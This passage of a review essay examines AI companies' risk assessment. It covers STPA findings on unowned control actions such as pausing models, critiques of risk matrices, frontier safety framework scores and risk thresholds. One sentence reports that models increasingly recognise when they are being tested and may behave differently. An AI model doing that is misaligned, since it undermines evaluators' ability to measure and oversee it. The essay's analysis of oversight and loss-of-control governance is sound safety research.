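Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that uses AI agents to write its own code. Their findings about governance come from one of the related methods, system-theoretic early concept analysis. Analysts using this method take a description of how an organisation intends to control something and check whether each task has someone responsible for it and a way to tell whether it is working. AI companies don't publish such a description in one place, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from safety policies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company documents, and legislation.

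They found four control actions with no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model can access
- assessing catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models, and summarising them every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model, or moving its work elsewhere, if confidence in it falls too far
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The public documents don't show who is responsible for the quarterly summaries and the incident reports, which is especially surprising because California law requires both. Carlucci and colleagues also found that the documents describe the tools that enforce several security policies but not who writes those policies. Reviewers check individual code changes, but no one has the stated job of checking whether many small changes have weakened a policy over time.

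Carlucci and colleagues are less convincing when they say the documents name someone who can expand a model's use before a full audit, but nobody who can reduce it. Their own table gives the same executive the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The documents seem to lack only a named person responsible for pausing a model that is already in use.

Carlucci and colleagues found these gaps in public documents, and they acknowledge that companies may have owners for these tasks without disclosing them. Their generic company also combines material from several real ones, so a gap in it doesn't show that any particular company has the same gap. Other analysts might have drawn a different control structure from the same documents. Carlucci and colleagues don't say which gaps matter most, because that would require data on incidents and day-to-day operations that only the companies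 have. But a company could easily check the four missing owners by writing a name next to each task.

Carlucci and colleagues cite Koessler and Schuett when they leave out bow ties, although Koessler and Schuett recommend bow ties and only "encourage" STPA. The citation supports the criticism that bow ties neglect interactions, but not the decision to leave them out. Carlucci and colleagues argue more convincingly themselves that a company might lose control of its AI gradually, without any clear event to put in the middle of the diagram. That is a good reason not to use a bow tie for gradual loss of control, but it doesn't count against using one for a stolen model or a user who gets round a rate limit.

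### Checklists

Some decisions, such as which research to pursue or publish, are made too often for a full analysis each time but could add up to a serious risk. Koessler and Schuett encourage companies to give employees checklists for these decisions. A checklist can include rules, such as consulting a manager if the answer to a question is yes, or a risk team can review the answers. The AI safety researchers Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a checklist in 2022 to help researchers judge how a project would affect existential risk, including indirectly through competition.

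Yes-or-no questions are quick to answer, but they cover only dangers that the checklist's writers thought of. Open questions are better at catching unexpected dangers, but they take more expertise to answer. Employees may also fill in a long checklist carelessly, so a sensible compromise is a few yes-or-no questions and one open question about anything unusual.

### Risk matrices

To build a risk matrix, a company rates how bad each risk would be and how likely it is over a stated period, usually on scales of three to five levels. The levels can be numbers, such as deaths and probabilities, or words, such as "minor" and "major". Each combination of levels has a cell in the matrix, and the company gives each cell a priority. It can also add rules, such as that staff must reduce any risk in the worst cell. A Delphi panel can supply the likelihood ratings.

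Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend risk matrices because they are easy to use and let a company compare catastrophic risks with financial or reputational ones. They suggest adding "global" as a level above "catastrophic" and say companies could give consequences more weight than likelihood.

If likelihood is too uncertain, Koessler and Schuett suggest rating vulnerability instead, as high, medium or low. The rating depends mainly on whether the company has effective controls, which it can investigate with bow ties and STPA. Staff can also consider how quickly the harm would develop and whether someone would cause it deliberately.

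Rating vulnerability has an advantage because a company knows more about its own safeguards than about terrorists' plans. But the company still has to estimate likelihood, since judging whether a safeguard is effective involves judging how likely it is to fail. Two attacks that would be equally harmful and equally hard to stop could also get the same priority, even if terrorists were a hundred times more likely to attempt one of them.

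Koessler and Schuett warn that companies have to make value judgments, such as how many deaths are as bad as lasting environmental damage. They also warn that the ratings depend on how finely staff divide the risks. Suppose a company calls anything with a probability of at least 10% "likely". A 20% risk of misuse is then likely, but if staff split it into four separate risks of 5%, all four become unlikely, even though the overall risk hasn't changed. They also point out that priorities can't be added together, so two risks in the lowest category aren't necessarily as serious as one in the next category up.

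### Cox's objection

Cox (2008) had already pointed out in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, a more basic problem that these warnings don't cover. Suppose a matrix has one scale for probability and one for consequence, each running from 0 to 1 and split into two levels at 0.5. Expected loss is probability times consequence.

| Risk | Probability | Consequence | Priority | Expected loss |
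|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 (high) | 0.51 (high) | Top | 0.26 |
| B | 0.49 (low) | 1.00 (high) | Middle | 0.49 |

Risk A ranks above risk B, although A's expected loss is only about half of B's. This should trouble a company even more if it is especially worried about disasters, because B would also do more damage if it happened.

Giving more weight to consequences doesn't solve the problem. If the company moved B's cell up to top priority, a risk in that cell with a probability of 0.01 and a consequence of 0.51 would have the same priority as A, even though its expected loss of about 0.005 is 51 times smaller. Adding more levels would make such errors smaller, but two very different risks could still share a cell.

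Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. Matrices can even do worse than chance when more frequent risks tend to be less severe. Suppose that probability and consequence always add up to 0.75 in the same two-by-two matrix. A risk with 0.375 for each is low on both scales and has an expected loss of 0.14. A risk with a probability of 0.6 and a consequence of 0.15 gets a higher priority because its probability is high, but its expected loss is only 0.09. Whenever this matrix gives two such risks different priorities, it puts them in the wrong order, while random guesses would be right half the time.

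Risks at AI companies probably follow a similar pattern, with minor misuse common and catastrophes rare. This makes matrices less suitable for comparing catastrophes with everyday business risks, which is one of the main uses Koessler and Schuett recommend. A matrix won't necessarily do worse than chance, though, since that depends on the numbers and the cut-offs.

Comparing catastrophes only with one another causes a different problem, because most would get the highest consequence rating. Five million deaths and human extinction could both count as "global", even though extinction would kill about 1,600 times as many people. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that such rankings can hide important differences when one risk is orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

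Better design can help. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?* presents a matrix, used in the UK's 2020 National Risk Register, whose cells get bigger as the risk increases. In a study, people using it to compare risks answered 11 of 18 questions correctly, which still leaves too many mistakes for decisions about catastrophes.

A matrix can still reliably rank two risks if the ratings are right and one risk is in a higher category on both scales, because that risk has the larger expected loss. The company can also use the matrix to show everyone's ratings so that colleagues can challenge them, and to select risks for closer study. For example, it could separately analyse every risk with the highest consequence rating, however unlikely it seems. It shouldn't use the matrix to choose between a likelier risk and a more harmful one, or to divide up its safety budget. If it has usable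 estimates of probability and harm, it can compare expected losses directly. Otherwise, putting guesses into a matrix won't make them more accurate. Cox's advice to use matrices "with caution" and explain the judgments behind them is better than a strong recommendation.

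## What the paper told companies to do, and what has been taken up

Whichever techniques a company picks, it has to decide when to use them, who should take part and what to do with the results. Koessler and Schuett answer these questions briefly near the end of their paper.

Koessler and Schuett want companies to assess risks continuously, starting with a general assessment and repeating it at regular intervals and whenever circumstances change. Companies should also assess risks before each major decision. In 2023, companies concentrated on the decision to release a model. Koessler and Schuett want them to begin before training, with further assessments before the final large training run, before fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a model), and even before dangerous capability evaluations. Starting early matters because thieves could steal a finished model, or employees could misuse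 it, before the company releases it.

The 2023 expert survey supports this timing, because almost as many respondents wanted assessments before training (94%) as before deployment (98%), a difference of about two people. The respondents came from AGI companies, universities and civil society, so the support didn't come only from outside the companies. But respondents could agree whether they had in mind a two-hour meeting or a six-month study, so the survey is good evidence about when experts want assessments but no evidence about which techniques they prefer.

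None of the ten techniques has a fixed trigger. Scenario analysis and typologies are best for background knowledge, checklists only make sense for specific decisions, and the others suit both. Koessler and Schuett advise using several on the same problem. For the model good at chemistry, staff might find the poisoning risk with a typology, ask a Delphi panel how likely it is, check the safeguards with a bow tie and rank the risk in a matrix. A risk missing from the typology would never reach the panel, though, which is a good reason to use a second way of finding risks.

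Companies choosing between cheap and expensive techniques should consider the value of information, meaning how much the results could improve a decision. A three-month Delphi study, however accurate, has no value for a release decision if managers would release the model whatever the study found.

Koessler and Schuett also want assessments done by people who know both the technique and the subject, since a badly done assessment can create a false sense of security. They suggest hiring experienced risk analysts and holding workshops with staff from different departments. The workshops should cover human and organisational problems as well as technical ones, a lesson the aviation industry learned over decades. Finally, they say companies must make sure the results affect decisions, which may be harder and more expensive than getting the results. This is probably the most important advice in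 the paper, but Koessler and Schuett offer little detail on how to follow it.

### Uptake by researchers

The clearest case of direct influence is *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who write AI standards. It describes eight of the ten techniques and cites Koessler and Schuett for each. The other two, checklists and typologies, have no entry of their own among its risk assessment techniques. Ze Shen Chin, who co-wrote the catalogue, had given Koessler and Schuett feedback on an earlier version of their paper.

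Gipiškis and colleagues wrote the entries so that others could paste them into standards and codes of practice. They describe each technique but deliberately don't say when to use it, so they leave out which techniques Koessler and Schuett recommend most strongly. They also put the entries in the public domain, so a future standard could draw on Koessler and Schuett's work without citing it.

The scoring method suggested in the entry on risk matrices makes the technique worse. Companies would multiply a likelihood score by a severity score and concentrate on the risks with the highest results. In the paper's example, likelihood runs from level 1 (below 1%) to level 5 (above 90%), and severity runs from level 1 (a mild inconvenience) to level 5 (a death, or more than $10 million in damage). An almost certain inconvenience scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a death with a probability just under 1% scores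 1 × 5 = 5. A pandemic with the same probability would also score 5, because the severity scale goes no higher, so a company that used these scales for catastrophic risks would give the pandemic no more priority than the inconvenience.

Other studies also cite the paper, including *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). But a citation doesn't show where researchers learned a technique, and the STPA study also cites the handbook by Leveson and Thomas, which explains the method in far more detail.

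Researchers have also used one of the paper's techniques without any sign that the paper influenced them. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), interviewers asked developers of AI agents to draw a bow tie diagram for a risk they had tried to reduce, and to describe the trade-offs they had made. The interviewers explained the diagram first, so the study shows that developers can use the technique once it has been explained, but not that their companies had adopted it.

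On the whole, researchers seem to have cited the paper without testing its advice or arguing with it. The closest thing to a debate is that Touzet and colleagues argue for fault trees and Carlucci and colleagues chose to leave out bow ties.

### Official reports and the EU Code of Practice

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review for policymakers, includes five of the paper's ten techniques: taxonomies, scenario analysis, the Delphi technique, risk matrices and bow tie analysis. Its examples of scenario analysis, risk matrices and bow tie analysis come from industries such as banking, oil and energy, not from AI.

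The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, adds fishbone diagrams and STPA, which brings the total to seven, and gives more examples from AI. But it cites Koessler and Schuett only for bow ties and credits other sources for the rest. Since all seven techniques were well known in other industries before 2023, the overlap is weak evidence that the paper shaped the list. The list is also not a set of recommendations, because the report says that policy recommendations are outside its scope. It adds that there is still little evidence of how well AI risk management works in practice.

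Nearly two years after Koessler and Schuett's paper, an international group of AI scientists mentioned scenario analysis, the Delphi technique and bow tie analysis in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). They wrote that such techniques were "not yet widely used in AI risk assessment".

The European Union has given companies a stronger reason to assess risks than a paper could. In 2025 it published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help companies comply with the AI Act, and by December more than two dozen had signed, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Code covers evaluations, risk assessment, risk mitigation, security and incident reporting for the most advanced models. These are standard parts of risk management, so including them doesn't show that the Code draws on Koessler and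 Schuett's paper.

### What companies do instead

AI companies have policies, called frontier safety frameworks, that explain how they will limit severe risks. They have mostly built these around dangerous capability evaluations. A company defines levels of capability and says what it will do if a model reaches one. OpenAI, for example, has two levels. If a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, it is "High", and OpenAI requires safeguards and security controls. If it could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, it is "Critical", and OpenAI halts further development until its protections meet a stricter standard.

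The companies have a good defence for this approach. Koessler and Schuett said that companies need these evaluations, and the results have affected decisions. In 2025, several developers announced that a new model had triggered an early warning, or that they couldn't rule out that it had crossed a capability threshold, and they strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. Evaluations also measure an existing model, whereas a Delphi panel may have to guess about a future one.

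A test of what a model can do doesn't show how many people would misuse it or whether the safeguards would stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently. Companies therefore need a way to estimate risk using test results.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all refer in their frameworks to threat modelling, which means working out how a model could contribute to harm. Threat modelling has something in common with scenario analysis and the fishbone method but isn't one of the paper's ten techniques. The clearest match is the basic risk matrix in the chipmaker NVIDIA's framework. NVIDIA also defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability, which is very similar to the extended version of FMEA, a technique Koessler and Schuett rejected.

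### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get by matching the best of the 12 on every criterion.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of 12 | Peer ceiling |
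|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

No company scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. This is the gap that scenario analysis and risk typologies could most obviously help to fill. The companies mostly monitor two to four familiar areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and few explain why they leave others out.

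On timing, Anthropic scored 100% because it said how often it would evaluate models, measured in both months and added computing power. The South Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven companies scored 10% or less.

The companies also said little about who would make sure that the results affect decisions. Seven gave no role to internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a post similar to a chief risk officer. No company scored above 50% for a clear policy of stopping work if its safeguards fall short. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for outsiders to verify their security measures, and each scored 25% for it. None of the 12 companies promised not to interfere with external evaluators' findings.

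Stelling and colleagues took the criteria for these scores from a framework that SaferAI researchers, including some of the same people, had published earlier in 2025. The scores don't measure how far companies have adopted the ten techniques. A company can lose marks for managing risk badly or for organising its policy differently from what SaferAI recommends. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasons for each score so that readers can check them.

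They describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark, drawn from industries with decades of practice, and accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They scored only the text of the frameworks, so a company with excellent procedures would do badly if it didn't publish them, and it could raise its score by making promises it doesn't keep. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the evaluation report it had promised in its framework. The scores are out of date for at least one company, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version they had assessed.

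Even so, vague wording matters more now that these documents have legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework says that a company "may consider" pausing, it is hard to see how the company could break that promise. The law could encourage companies to promise less, unless regulators also set a minimum.

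### How much risk is acceptable

Koessler and Schuett left open how much risk a company should accept. In their chapter on risk evaluation, they assumed that the company had already decided. They also noted that setting a limit is circular, because a company needs risk assessments to choose a sensible limit but needs a limit to evaluate the risks.

Koessler and Schuett returned to the question a year later with Markus Anderljung, a colleague at GovAI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) compares three kinds of limit. Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Capability thresholds are based on what the model can do. Risk thresholds directly limit how likely and how severe a harm may be.

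Other industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for AI companies to apply risk thresholds directly. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

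Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 increase in the yearly probability of a biological attack, and that ten groups a year would try to use its model to carry one out. Without safeguards, the company could accept a model that raises each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 100,000. If safeguards stop 99% of the groups from getting any help, it could accept an increase of about 1 in 1,000 for the groups that still get help. The company would then ask experts which evaluation result corresponds to that increase, and use that result as its capability threshold for a model with those safeguards.

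If there were 100 groups instead of ten, the permitted increase would be ten times smaller. The cybersecurity experts in SaferAI's study disagreed most about quantities like the number of attackers. A capability threshold therefore still relies on guesses, but it lets the company make them before a release date is at stake and show outsiders its assumptions.

This partly answers one of Koessler and colleagues' objections to risk thresholds, that companies would have an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Companies still have this incentive when they decide how many attackers to assume, but outsiders can challenge a published assumption more easily than a verdict that a model is safe. The main argument for risk thresholds is that they tie a company's decisions to the harm society cares about. They may also prevent motivated reasoning about what is acceptable and keep companies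 from committing too early to particular safety measures.

A limit on how much a model may *increase* risk also needs a fixed baseline. If each new model may add 0.01 percentage points to the existing risk, 100 models could add one percentage point without any of them breaking the rule. The versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had a similar problem, because they allowed the companies to consider competitors' practices when judging whether their own safeguards were adequate. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. This could intensify the commercial race between companies.

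How much risk is acceptable depends partly on how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on safeguards, and how cautious to be when the numbers are uncertain, so better estimates alone wouldn't settle it. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, though they encourage companies to start experimenting with them. This division of labour is sensible because most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in a company's decisions.

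Companies have so far defined at most one of the two parts of a risk threshold, severity and probability. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm would be acceptable. None of the 12 companies combined severity and probability into a single limit, and all scored below 25% for defining their risk tolerance.

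Companies' capability thresholds still differ substantially, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026). This makes it hard for outsiders to compare companies or check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose common thresholds. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they base these on expected harm, much as Koessler and colleagues had suggested. For AI that automates AI research, they use the observed rate of AI progress. That may be easier to measure than expected harm, but someone still has to decide what rate is too fast.
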